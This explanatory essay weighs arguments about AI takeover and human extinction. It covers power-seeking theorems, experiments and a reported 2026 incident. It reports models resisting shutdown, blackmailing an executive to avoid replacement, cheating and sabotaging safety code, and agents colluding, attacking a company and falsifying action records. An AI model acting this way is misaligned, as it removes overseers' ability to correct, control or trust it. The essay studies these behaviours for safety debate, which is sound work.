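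The claim that an AI system would try to keep its goals is disputed. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent can abandon a goal without failing to do what its current goals require, because once it abandons the goal, it no longer has it. The argument that a system would resist being switched off doesn't face this difficulty, since a system that is about to be switched off still has its goal.

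Under Bostrom's reasoning, a system has a motive to acquire resources, but not necessarily to kill anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares try to show how the first motive could lead to killing people. Their book, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, considers whether people would be useful to a superintelligence as trading partners and why it wouldn't leave us alone in such a big universe, according to the book's *Resources for Chapter 5*. They answer that trade protects the weaker side only while the stronger side can't get more by taking what the weaker side has. In their view, the size of the universe wouldn't protect us much either, because Earth is the nearest supply of matter and energy, and because humans could build a second superintelligence that would be a serious rival to the first.

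This argument works if the system doesn't care about people at all. If it cares even a little, it might spare them, since leaving them Earth would mean giving up only a tiny part of what a superintelligence could eventually use. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which can seek power without destroying every competitor, partly because they may care at least a little about the welfare of people elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that training would leave an AI with no such concern, or only a distorted version of it. Their comparison with evolution shows that this could happen, but not that it probably would.

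### The theorem in miniature

You can see the mathematical version of instrumental convergence in a choice with four outcomes. An AI system's operators are about to switch it off. If it lets them, the only outcome is "off". If it stays on, it can go on to reach A, B or C, whichever it prefers. You know nothing about its goal, so you treat every ranking of the four outcomes as equally likely. Each outcome has a one in four chance of coming top, which gives:

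P(staying on is best) = 3/4

Counting the rankings gives the same answer, without assuming that the system fears death. There are 24 ways to order four outcomes, and "off" comes first in six of them. If staying on left 99 outcomes reachable, it would be best in 99% of the rankings.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a much more general result. It defines an agent's power in a situation as, roughly, how well the agent could do on average across many possible goals. Suppose one choice leaves open futures matching all those the other offers, plus some more. If you take any goal and shuffle which outcomes it rewards, at least as many of the shuffled goals favour the choice with more futures as favour the other. An agent that is switched off usually has no further options, so if it maximises its long-run average reward, most shuffles favour staying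 on. In Pac-Man, for example, most ways of rewarding the possible states of the game make it best not to run into a ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

The theorem covers agents that always make the best possible choice, in a world with finitely many states that they can observe completely. No real AI system is like that, though Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to carry over. They also conjecture that such agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but acknowledge that they don't yet understand formally when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

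### Why the theorem doesn't get to takeover

Thorstad objects that training doesn't choose goals at random. Suppose developers train a system to accept being switched off, and the training works 99 times out of 100. The chance that the system prefers to stay on is then 1%, however many outcomes it could reach by staying on. Thorstad gives the example of meeting an old lady who wants to cross the street. He could help, rob, blackmail or murder her. Most of these options are crimes, but that doesn't make him likely to commit one, because his values weren't chosen at random. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but they think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

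Thorstad also shows that the result depends heavily on how you describe the options. He replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the system can enter but never leave, where it might count sheep in different ways. If Dreamland has 100 final outcomes and A, B and C stay as they were, the best outcome for a random goal is in Dreamland in 100 cases out of 103, or about 97%. If real systems behaved like this, you could make them safe by giving them a Dreamland to enter. If, as he suspects, they would treat Dreamland as just another way of being switched off, then counting outcomes is not a good way to predict their behaviour.

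A system that resists being switched off won't necessarily seek to rule the world. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people and the law. For the same reason, the argument has to show that an AI system would seek so much power that humanity permanently lost control, not just that power would be useful to it or that it would seek some. In the theorem, "power" only means being well placed to achieve your goals, which even a system devoted to saving whales would seek.

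Gallow grants more of the argument. He assumes that a superintelligence, which he calls Sia, has desires drawn at random, and asks what it would probably do. He finds that Sia would tend to favour actions with more predictable results, keeping its present desires and having more choices later, but he finds no general tendency to acquire resources or improve itself. For example, if Sia's only desire is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, building an empire first would delay the delivery.

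It isn't clear that Gallow's three tendencies would make Sia dangerous to people. She might have more choices to make in a world that still contained other decision-makers. One choice can also be more likely than another and still be unlikely. Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

Gallow's model also makes the unrealistic assumption that how much Sia values one possible world is unrelated to how much she values any other, however similar. Real goals follow patterns. If a system wants as many paperclips as possible, factories will help it in almost any world, so resources could matter more than the model suggests. But if the pattern comes from human data and careful training, the system may have good reasons to leave people alone. Researchers have started testing real models because counting imaginary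 goals can't show which patterns training produces.

### What experiments have found

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a non-profit, tested whether language models would let someone switch them off. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), they gave models some simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next one. The models could edit the script that carried out the shutdown. Across more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, how often they interfered with the shutdown varied greatly with the model and the wording of the prompt. In the worst case, a model did so 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to.

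This looks like the miniature example, since a computer that has shut down can't finish its maths problems. But the models may have been unsure which instruction came first. When Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined an earlier version of the test, they told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, and the resistance disappeared. Uncertainty about the instructions therefore explains the early results better than it explains the 97% figure. Even so, a model can disobey a clear instruction without having any lasting wish to survive.

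In the best-known experiment, reported in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, gave each of 16 models control of an email account at an invented company. The emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Nobody had told the models to protect themselves. Some blackmailed him even after writing in their reasoning that it was unethical.

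Critics reasonably call this set-up artificial. The researchers put the compromising secret in plain view and deliberately closed off most of the gentler options, and a model trained on thousands of thrillers could predict where the story was heading. The researchers said they had seen no such behaviour in real use. They also found that Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was a test. So recognising the artificial set-up seems to have made the model behave better, which is the opposite of what you would expect if it were only playing along with a story. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the researchers didn't control which runs fell into which group.

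In another experiment, published in *Nature* in January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues tested how training a model on one bad habit affects the rest of its behaviour. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the answers contained computer code with security flaws and didn't mention the flaws. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a set of questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The effect went away when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

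The training data in that experiment was deliberately bad, but Anthropic researchers got a similar result in late 2025 with coding tasks from the company's real training. They first gave a model documents that described ways to cheat. Once it had learned to cheat on the tasks, it also sabotaged code for safety research in 12% of trials. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable removed most of the wider misbehaviour, although the cheating continued. Both results support the claim that rewarding one behaviour can change many others. They also suggest that developers can sometimes prevent this with quite simple changes.

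OpenAI's agents broke into a real company in July, so this behavior is no longer confined to invented stories. But none of these experiments found a model that pursued a stable, long-term goal from one task to the next. The takeover argument requires such a goal, and a model that blackmails someone in one conversation and helpfully edits a spreadsheet in the next doesn't seem to have one.

Testing is also getting harder, because a good result is weaker evidence if the model detects that it is being tested. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, behaved much better in tests of this kind but often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to recognising tests, misbehaviour rose in some cases.

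### Why sceptics expect AI to be harmless

The two sides mostly want the same things. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyse arguments about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, and found that disagreements about existential risk came mainly from different forecasts and different beliefs about cause and effect. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that nobody can control a superintelligence permanently, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about matters such as how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

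Many sceptics think of AI as a tool. AI Impacts notes that people already own software that is far better than they are at particular tasks and makes many decisions for them, and they haven't lost control as a result. Gallow asks why a system that plays chess or directs air traffic would need to want anything at all. A chess program doesn't need to want anything in the sense of caring about it, but it still defends its queen. An AI agent that works for hours towards a result likewise has to find ways round obstacles, and companies sell agents because they do this. The comparison with tools is convincing for a program that answers one question and stops, but much less so for an agent told to get something done.

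LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* in 2019 that the urge to dominate comes from evolution. Social animals that competed for status had more offspring, whereas AI systems have no such history, and engineers have no reason to give them the urge. Bostrom agrees that machines needn't have human drives, and thinks an AI could be less like us than an alien, since even an alien would have evolved. But a system without ambition or resentment might also lack compassion and loyalty. LeCun and Zador's argument is a good answer to films in which robots want revenge, but it doesn't address the claim that a system might resist being switched off because it then couldn't finish its task.

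The more promising reason for optimism is that language models learn human norms along with human language. Russell once imagined telling a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and the machine giving everyone tumours so that it could run more trials. Thorstad put this scenario to GPT-4o, which refused and explained why it would be wrong. His test was only an informal conversation, but it suggests that a capable language model is unlikely to destroy the world by taking an instruction too literally.

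The blackmail experiment showed that a model can learn norms and still break them. The text that models learn from also contains much cruelty and ambition, and many stories about AI systems that turn on their makers. Developers then train the models further by rewarding results, which can teach them to cheat. The same kind of training can also reward honesty, so it isn't in itself a reason for pessimism. The experiments make it hard to believe that a system will be safe just because nobody meant it to do harm. They are much weaker evidence that its goals would be bad enough, and lasting enough, to lead it to try to remove humanity.

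### When somebody does want harm

The points above don't matter if a person deliberately uses AI to kill people. AI Impacts argues that large projects have always needed many workers, which makes it hard to organise one to end humanity, because most people would refuse to join and others would try to stop it. If AI can do most of the work, a handful of people might be enough. AI Impacts adds that this argument shows that the danger would rise, but not by how much. An AI system that refused harmful requests would help, but one that did whatever its user wanted would make the problem worse.

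## Could people keep control, or take it back?

Even a system with bad goals would do little harm if its developers noticed the problem and switched it off. Yann LeCun has made this argument for years. In a 2023 interview with The Hub, a Canadian news site, he said that engineers will start with systems much less intelligent than people, run them in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) and make them smarter gradually. Nobody, he said, will turn on a machine one day and discover that it is superintelligent. If engineers can't find a safe way to build it, "we're just not going to build it."

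LeCun's precedent is nuclear-powered transport. In the 1950s people seriously considered nuclear cars, and the US government paid for work on a nuclear-powered rocket, but both projects stopped because of the radiation and the risk of spreading nuclear material. He expects AI to turn out better, more like the jet engine, which took decades of careful engineering to make safe. When he made the same comparison in TIME's *Yann LeCun*, the editors added that thousands of passengers had died while the industry learned. Engineers could study each crash and make other planes safer, but nobody could learn from a permanent loss of control over AI in that way.

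LeCun has also written on Twitter that, at worst, researchers will fail to make advanced AI safe and so won't deploy it. *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* objects that this would put the risk at zero. *Munk AI debate*, a blog post about a debate LeCun took part in, compares his position with fire safety. Fires rarely spread through cities because fire departments and building codes prevent it. An outsider might call the danger small, but a fire chief can't take that prevention work for granted.

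LeCun's argument holds only if people see the danger in time, somebody has the authority to act, competitors don't carry on, and society can do without the system.

### Would anyone notice in time?

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented test so far. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises, some of them accidentally impossible. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and by 13 July they had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, even though they recognised it was outside their assigned task.

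According to METR, the agents were trying to pass their exercises. Those with impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat, wrongly believed that the automated scorer would check how they had reached their answers, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. This is far from a plan to rule the world, but it resembles the pattern Bostrom described, in which a modest goal gives a system reasons to seek information and access. Some agents risked failing their own exercise by running experiments to learn something useful to the group, and one agent coordinated hundreds of others.

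The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, but people rely on the same records to find out what agents have done.

The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report says the company identified its agents as the likely attackers on 20 July and moved to contain them. By then the attack had been over for a week. Being able to shut down an AI system is of little use to people who don't know which system to shut down. Anthropic had a similar delay. According to Anadolu Agency, the company disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations in misconfigured tests going back to April.

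Understanding an incident takes longer than stopping it. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. Investigators would have to trace the behaviour to its causes in training, determine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and check whether the developer's planned fixes would work. A company in a hurry could train another model before the inquiry finished.

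One of the investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last. The incident partly supports LeCun's prediction that weaker systems would come first and that people could learn from them, since a weaker system failed in public without causing a catastrophe. Whether it was the last warning depends on how quickly future systems learn to hide such behaviour, and we can't infer that from this incident.

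The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which an international panel of experts published in February, concluded that current systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control, as Axios notes. AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown to do that. The July agents showed limited forms of several of these abilities. They kept a joint project going for days, altered some records and reached a real company's systems. The attack faded when their runs ended, so the incident doesn't overturn the report's conclusion, but it does make that conclusion look less secure than it did in February.

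### Who would stop, and would their rivals?

OpenAI has halted work on its models more than once. Its post *Path to Astra* says that it paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model's results, for two weeks in August. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in another training run got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI ended that run and, according to Press Trust of India, said that it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. On 28 September Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably keep to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

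This is evidence for LeCun's view, because a company with a lot of money at stake found a model unsafe and kept it from the public. But the August pause was short, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting its largest run. Shelving a release also leaves the model inside the company, where the July agents were when they attacked.

OpenAI made these decisions itself. When LeCun says "we" won't build a dangerous system, he leaves open who "we" are and who decides what counts as dangerous. He told The Hub in 2023 that if scaling up language models did lead to human-level intelligence, those systems would be "intrinsically unsafe", and he bet that something more controllable would replace them within five years. He didn't think scaling would get that far. Others did, and more than three years later their companies are still scaling up language models.

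Even a company that agrees about the danger has to consider its rivals. Suppose five companies are each developing a system with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

If one company stops, it gives up its most valuable product to lower the chance by seven percentage points, to about 34%. All five together could remove the risk. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why an executive might sincerely fear a technology and still keep building it. In November, Amodei chose a delay over a full stop, which fits this pattern. Axios also cites pressure from investors and competition from Chinese models, some of which are free to download.

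Governments face the same problem on a larger scale. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how the idea of a race with China has taken hold in Washington. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level general AI first, and Donald Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues warn that the United States might lose the race, the race might start a war, or the winner might lose control of the AI it has built.

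The winner of a nuclear arms race has the weapons, whereas a superintelligent system might take power from the country that won the race to build it as well as from the loser. If both governments believed this, each would have a selfish reason to slow down. Rendall and colleagues also think that China doesn't yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, so an American sprint could push it into racing. But the two governments would struggle to trust each other to slow down, because nobody can measure a rival's AI as well as they can count its aircraft and missiles.

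Nuclear cars are therefore a poor precedent, because nobody feared that a rival would use them for conquest. The governments that lost interest in the cars kept building nuclear weapons, despite knowing the danger, because other governments had them.

Nuclear cars were also easy to give up because nobody owned one. Leaded petrol is a better guide to what happens when people rely on a harmful technology. People did stop using it in cars, but that took most of a century. Doctors warned about it in the 1920s, rich countries began phasing it out in the 1970s, and the last country stopped selling it for cars in 2021. Switching off an AI model in a laboratory costs its developer money, but if hospitals and banks used the model every hour, switching it off could hurt people straight away. Hospital and bank managers would need a very good reason to do it.

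### How people could lose control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people might lose control even if no AI system rebelled. Every system could do what its owner asked, and every decision to use one could make sense at the time.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the idea that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. These systems also can't run without people, which gives those in charge a reason to keep people alive, educated and fairly content. The researchers think this dependence matters more than we notice, because it has always been there.

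They begin with the economy. About 60% of US national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. You can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want your money, and you have money mainly because somebody wants your work. If AI can do that work better and more cheaply, companies that keep employing people will lose business to those that don't. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and workers moved to other ones, but AI might compete for nearly all mental work, including the new jobs displaced workers would move to.

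Expecting automation can speed it up, because students have less reason to spend ten years learning a profession that might disappear, and employers have less reason to train them. Rising pay wouldn't be much reassurance. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse before it is complete.

People could lose influence without becoming poorer. Suppose, for illustration, that an economy grows tenfold while labour's share of income falls from 60% to 6%. Total wages stay the same, because 6% of 1,000 equals 60% of 100. But businesses have much less reason to care what workers want, because wages are a much smaller part of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In their more extreme version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

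Culture has depended on people in a similar way. An ideology that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful a successful ideology could be. If AI systems write, recommend and respond to much of what circulates, ideas could spread without leaving anyone better off. Many people might also prefer AI companions, which are more patient than a friend or spouse.

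An early example is Sydney, an unstable and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote about it so much that it entered the training data of later models, and some unrelated models will imitate it after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, but it is interesting because models reproduce it so easily even though people had no need for it.

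The last part of the argument is that AI could make states less dependent on their citizens. Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, and a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd. AI could bring in much of the revenue, do the paperwork and run the surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from sources such as oil and can give its people less attention.

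These changes could reinforce one another. Companies that grow rich from AI can lobby for looser rules and advertise to make automation more acceptable, which makes them richer. Fixing a problem in one area can also create a problem in another. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, that replaces lost wages, but people then rely on the government for income while it no longer needs their taxes.

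Each step is plausible and some have historical parallels, but nobody has measured the whole process. Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to track it, such as counting how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. The economic part has barely started, since most executives in the survey Cunningham and colleagues cite had seen no effect on employment.

### Would ownership, votes and courts be enough?

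The simplest objection is that machines aren't paid wages, so their owners will keep the profits. People who own shares in AI companies, directly or through pension funds, could lose their jobs and still have money and influence. This works best for people who already own a lot, and those with no savings gain nothing unless a government redistributes some of the proceeds. Even the rich may lose influence during rapid growth. Kulveit and colleagues cite the argument that English landowners were in a very strong position when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

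Critics of the gradual argument sometimes concede that most people could lose influence, but they expect some shareholders, directors and officials to keep theirs, since they would have a motive to notice what was happening and AI advisers to help them. The result would be an oligarchy, in which humans still controlled the future. People outside the ruling group might find it hard to tell this apart from control by AI, but the difference matters a great deal for the remedy, because people can redistribute power that other people hold.

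Voting is another possible defence. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a corporate legal form for AI agents and considers the objection that this would hasten human disempowerment. It replies that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments could redistribute income to people who lose their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that voting would remain effective. Politicians might rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and explain what the laws mean. Elections could continue but have less and less effect, and a government with an automated police force would have less to fear from ignoring the results.

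The evidence from oil states is mixed. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, says that most citizens of rentier states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, where governments have spent a good deal of their oil money on housing, jobs and subsidies. Their citizens have very little say in who governs them, so these two countries are better examples of relative disempowerment than of destitution. Norway is rich in oil and still democratic, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and it never stopped taxing its citizens. This supports the advice in *Position* to pass AI tax laws early, while governments still need their voters.

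Laws could also help. They can require a human to approve important decisions, forbid AI systems from owning property, or give people a right to an explanation they can understand. But each rule costs companies money, and the more it costs, the harder they will try to get around it. A country that keeps strict rules may also fall behind one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps unless countries agree on them.

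A stronger objection is that people could reverse delegation. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people might recognise a sudden takeover only when it was too late, whereas a slow loss of influence would give them time to study the problem and respond, with powerful AI to help. The essay also argues that letting well-aligned AI make some decisions could increase people's effective control, because it might handle hard problems better than human leaders do.

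People can also dismiss an accountant, but whether they could dismiss an AI system depends on whether they had kept the means to do its work. If a tax office lets AI assess every return for 20 years, it may have no staff who know how to do it, no courses to train new ones, and a tax code too complicated for anyone to learn. The office would still be allowed to take the work back, but doing so would cost more each year. A country that wanted to keep that choice would therefore have to pay people who seem unnecessary while its rivals saved the money.

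Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the gradual scenarios leave out people's most obvious response to losing power, which is to fight back. In his view, the scenarios include every feedback loop that makes the loss worse and none that slows it. Strikes, lawsuits, boycotts, protest parties and dislike of the technology could all change how events unfold. People also react to what they expect. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and fear of superintelligence could likewise upend politics before superintelligence exists. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

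The autumn of 2026 looks a little like this. Sanders and Casar announced their bill about two weeks after Coxon resigned, when AI had taken very few people's jobs. That counts against any scenario in which the public never reacts. But the bill was unlikely to pass, and resistance can fail. Jedlička allows for bad outcomes too, since he expects the future to branch, and some of the branches involve serious conflict or countries that become locked into bad arrangements.

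### Are ordinary safeguards enough?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can keep control by fairly ordinary means. Engineers already have ways to make complicated machinery safe, such as auditing a system before use, monitoring it while it runs, restricting what it can access, and installing circuit breakers that stop it automatically when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect companies to let an AI system make important decisions until it has proved reliable on less important ones.

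Carelessness can also be bad for business. California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a self-driving car company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023. Cruise's owner later closed its taxi service. Waymo, which had a better safety record, expanded.

Because nobody can predict every failure, Narayanan and Kapoor focus largely on resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover. They prefer it to restricting powerful AI to a few approved developers, which would concentrate power and could allow a single failure at one of them to affect everyone.

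The July incident partly supports them. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were involved, so a defence outside the AI company worked after the ones inside had failed. LeCun similarly tells The Hub that well-meaning people outnumber bad actors, have more money, and will have the more powerful AI. *Munk AI debate* replies that this assumes somebody knows how to build powerful AI that stays on the side of well-meaning people.

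The incident also shows where ordinary safeguards are weak. The agents did the damage during testing, before they had earned anyone's trust on small tasks. Isolation failed, and the agents tampered with some of the records an auditor would need. Better versions of the same safeguards might work. OpenAI now has a detailed account of what went wrong, and aviation became safer by learning from such accounts.

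Gradual disempowerment is a different problem, and good safeguards might even make it worse. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on companies withholding authority from AI until it is reliable, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would hand over authority because AI is reliable. Auditing whether each system does its job well won't show whether a thousand such systems together have left people with nothing to decide. Somebody would have to check for that separately, and the remedy might be to deliberately keep a human process that works less well than the AI.

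David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that resilience is meaningless if humanity goes extinct, and that the main task is an international ban on developing more powerful AI (Krueger 2026). He says other measures would reduce the risk, but not to an acceptable level. His objection is strong if the harm would be permanent. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach is much more convincing for harms that people can survive and learn from, such as the break-in in July. A ban would require the United States and China to trust each other enough to stop together, and someone would need the power to check every large data centre in the world.

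## Could anything an AI did actually kill every human?

Losing control of AI would not in itself kill anyone, and a disaster that killed most people would leave others alive. But Nate Soares thinks the most likely outcome is "literally everyone on the planet dying", and he says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that this is what the warning is about.

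It is hard to say how AI would kill every human. Coxon wrote after his resignation that specific scenarios are very difficult to convey, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026). Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told the newspaper that the doomsday arguments were "sci-fi" and that AI companies find them tempting because they help with recruiting.

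People live in almost every climate, including places that outsiders seldom visit. To cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill nearly all of them and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 review of the possible causes, *Extinction of the human species*, calls total extinction "a very high bar", even for several catastrophes combined.

### How many survivors would be enough?

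Suppose an event kills 99.99% of eight billion people:

8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000 survivors

If 99.99% of the world's 8 billion people died, 800,000 would survive, which is roughly the population of San Francisco. Each further nine in the death rate divides the number of survivors by ten, so a rate of 99.9999% leaves 8,000. The rate would need ten nines (99.99999999%) before you would expect fewer than one survivor. Each step is probably harder than the one before, because the people still alive are the ones who were hardest to reach.

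The survivors' location also matters. If the 800,000 were a random sample of today's population, a city of ten million would have 1,000 of them, and the one survivor in a town of 10,000 might never meet anybody else. If the disaster missed a few remote regions instead, the survivors would still have their families, fields and tools.

In biology, a minimum viable population is the smallest group likely to survive. The definition varies, but *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* uses a typical one, a 99% chance of surviving for 100 years. Many published estimates for humans come from people planning space voyages.

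The lowest estimates of how many people a population needs to survive come from simulations with strict rules. Marin and Beluffi (2018), in *Computing the minimal crew*, found that 98 people could complete a 6,300-year space voyage in every run if someone reviewed the population each year and restricted who could have children. *World ships* (2020) compares this with other estimates and quotes the researchers' warning that 98 is a lower limit, because their program left out mutation and other genetic processes. In an earlier version with less flexible rules, a crew of 150 became inbred and shrank by about two thirds in 200 years.

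Cameron Smith's estimates, also in *World ships*, are much higher. Counting only births, deaths and the chance of finding a partner, he found that about 2,000 people could last for some centuries. When he also allowed for genetics and a possible disaster on the way, he recommended a crew of 14,000 to 44,000. *Mars Colonization* cites a minimum of 5,000 people for a colony on another planet.

A group also needs enough people to do the necessary work. Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, compared the hours of work a Mars settlement would need with the hours its members could supply. He found that the settlement would need at least 110 people to sustain itself, which he calls a rough estimate.

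Disaster survivors wouldn't have to manufacture their own air, and they could look for other groups. But nobody would have picked them for their health or skills, and they might be living through a famine. Even so, 800,000 survivors would be about 18 times the highest of these estimates, which is probably enough for the species to recover if many of them could reach one another.

Recovery could still fail later. In one of Smith's simulations, a settlement that started with 1,000 people collapsed after a chance disaster left too few potential couples. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes a similar warning about the whole species from researchers at RAND, an American think tank known for its work on nuclear strategy. They say a small population might be large enough to recover but still be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe.

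### The RAND study

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, examines whether AI could kill every human, not whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. The team then tried to disprove this hypothesis using nuclear war, engineered pathogens and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate).

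The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Vermeer expects that even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter, when smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that a war between the United States and Russia would kill over five billion people, leaving about three billion alive. Other modellers expect less smoke and fewer deaths.

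The team was less reassuring about whether AI could start such a war. According to the Los Angeles Times, it concluded that safeguards prevent this "at present" but might not if governments gave AI a part in launch decisions or an AI broke into the control systems.

The team was more worried about pathogens. It couldn't rule out that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction, but couldn't determine whether this was likely. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, and an AI would have to reach them after the society that ran its equipment had collapsed. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that even making a working pathogen would be very difficult, because designs that look right on a computer usually fail in practice. A terrible epidemic can also fall far short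 of extinction. Diseases that European colonists brought to the Americas killed about 90% of the indigenous population, by one estimate.

Geoengineering gave the clearest result. The team didn't think faster warming from carbon dioxide would kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But deliberately releasing enough of some far more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The researchers called this a true extinction threat and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but they weren't sure what AI would contribute, since the threat doesn't depend on it.

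Vermeer's team derived four requirements from these cases. An AI would have to aim at extinction, gain control of the relevant physical systems, persuade or deceive people for long enough to get their help and avoid discovery, and keep working after the people who maintained it had died. The team concluded that an attempt would fail if any of these was missing, but that somebody could plausibly build an AI that met all four, perhaps without meaning to.

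The wording of the hypothesis favours the sceptics. Only a scenario that is *conclusively* an extinction threat would refute it, so a merely possible one, such as the pandemic, is not enough. Vermeer writes that extinction would be very hard to bring about but that it isn't absurd to think AI could do it, and he doesn't claim to have shown that people are safe.

The aim could also come from a person. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind several nerve-agent attacks in the 1990s, wanted to kill everyone except its own members. The cult had several thousand members, so by some of the estimates above, humanity might have survived even if the plan had worked.

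### Could a superintelligence use a method nobody has thought of?

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that Vermeer's team gave no reason why an advanced AI would keep to those three methods. On this view, the researchers were trying to predict the plans of something much more intelligent than themselves, and could list only the methods people already knew about. Information Age's *How would AI actually kill all humans?* compares this to asking your dog to imagine thermonuclear war. The dog might know that cars are dangerous but have no idea that missiles exist.

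Lists of dangers have been incomplete before. Nobody in 1900 would have included nuclear fission, which was discovered in 1938 and used to destroy two cities in 1945. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks technologies nobody has developed yet are plausibly the greatest direct risk of human extinction.

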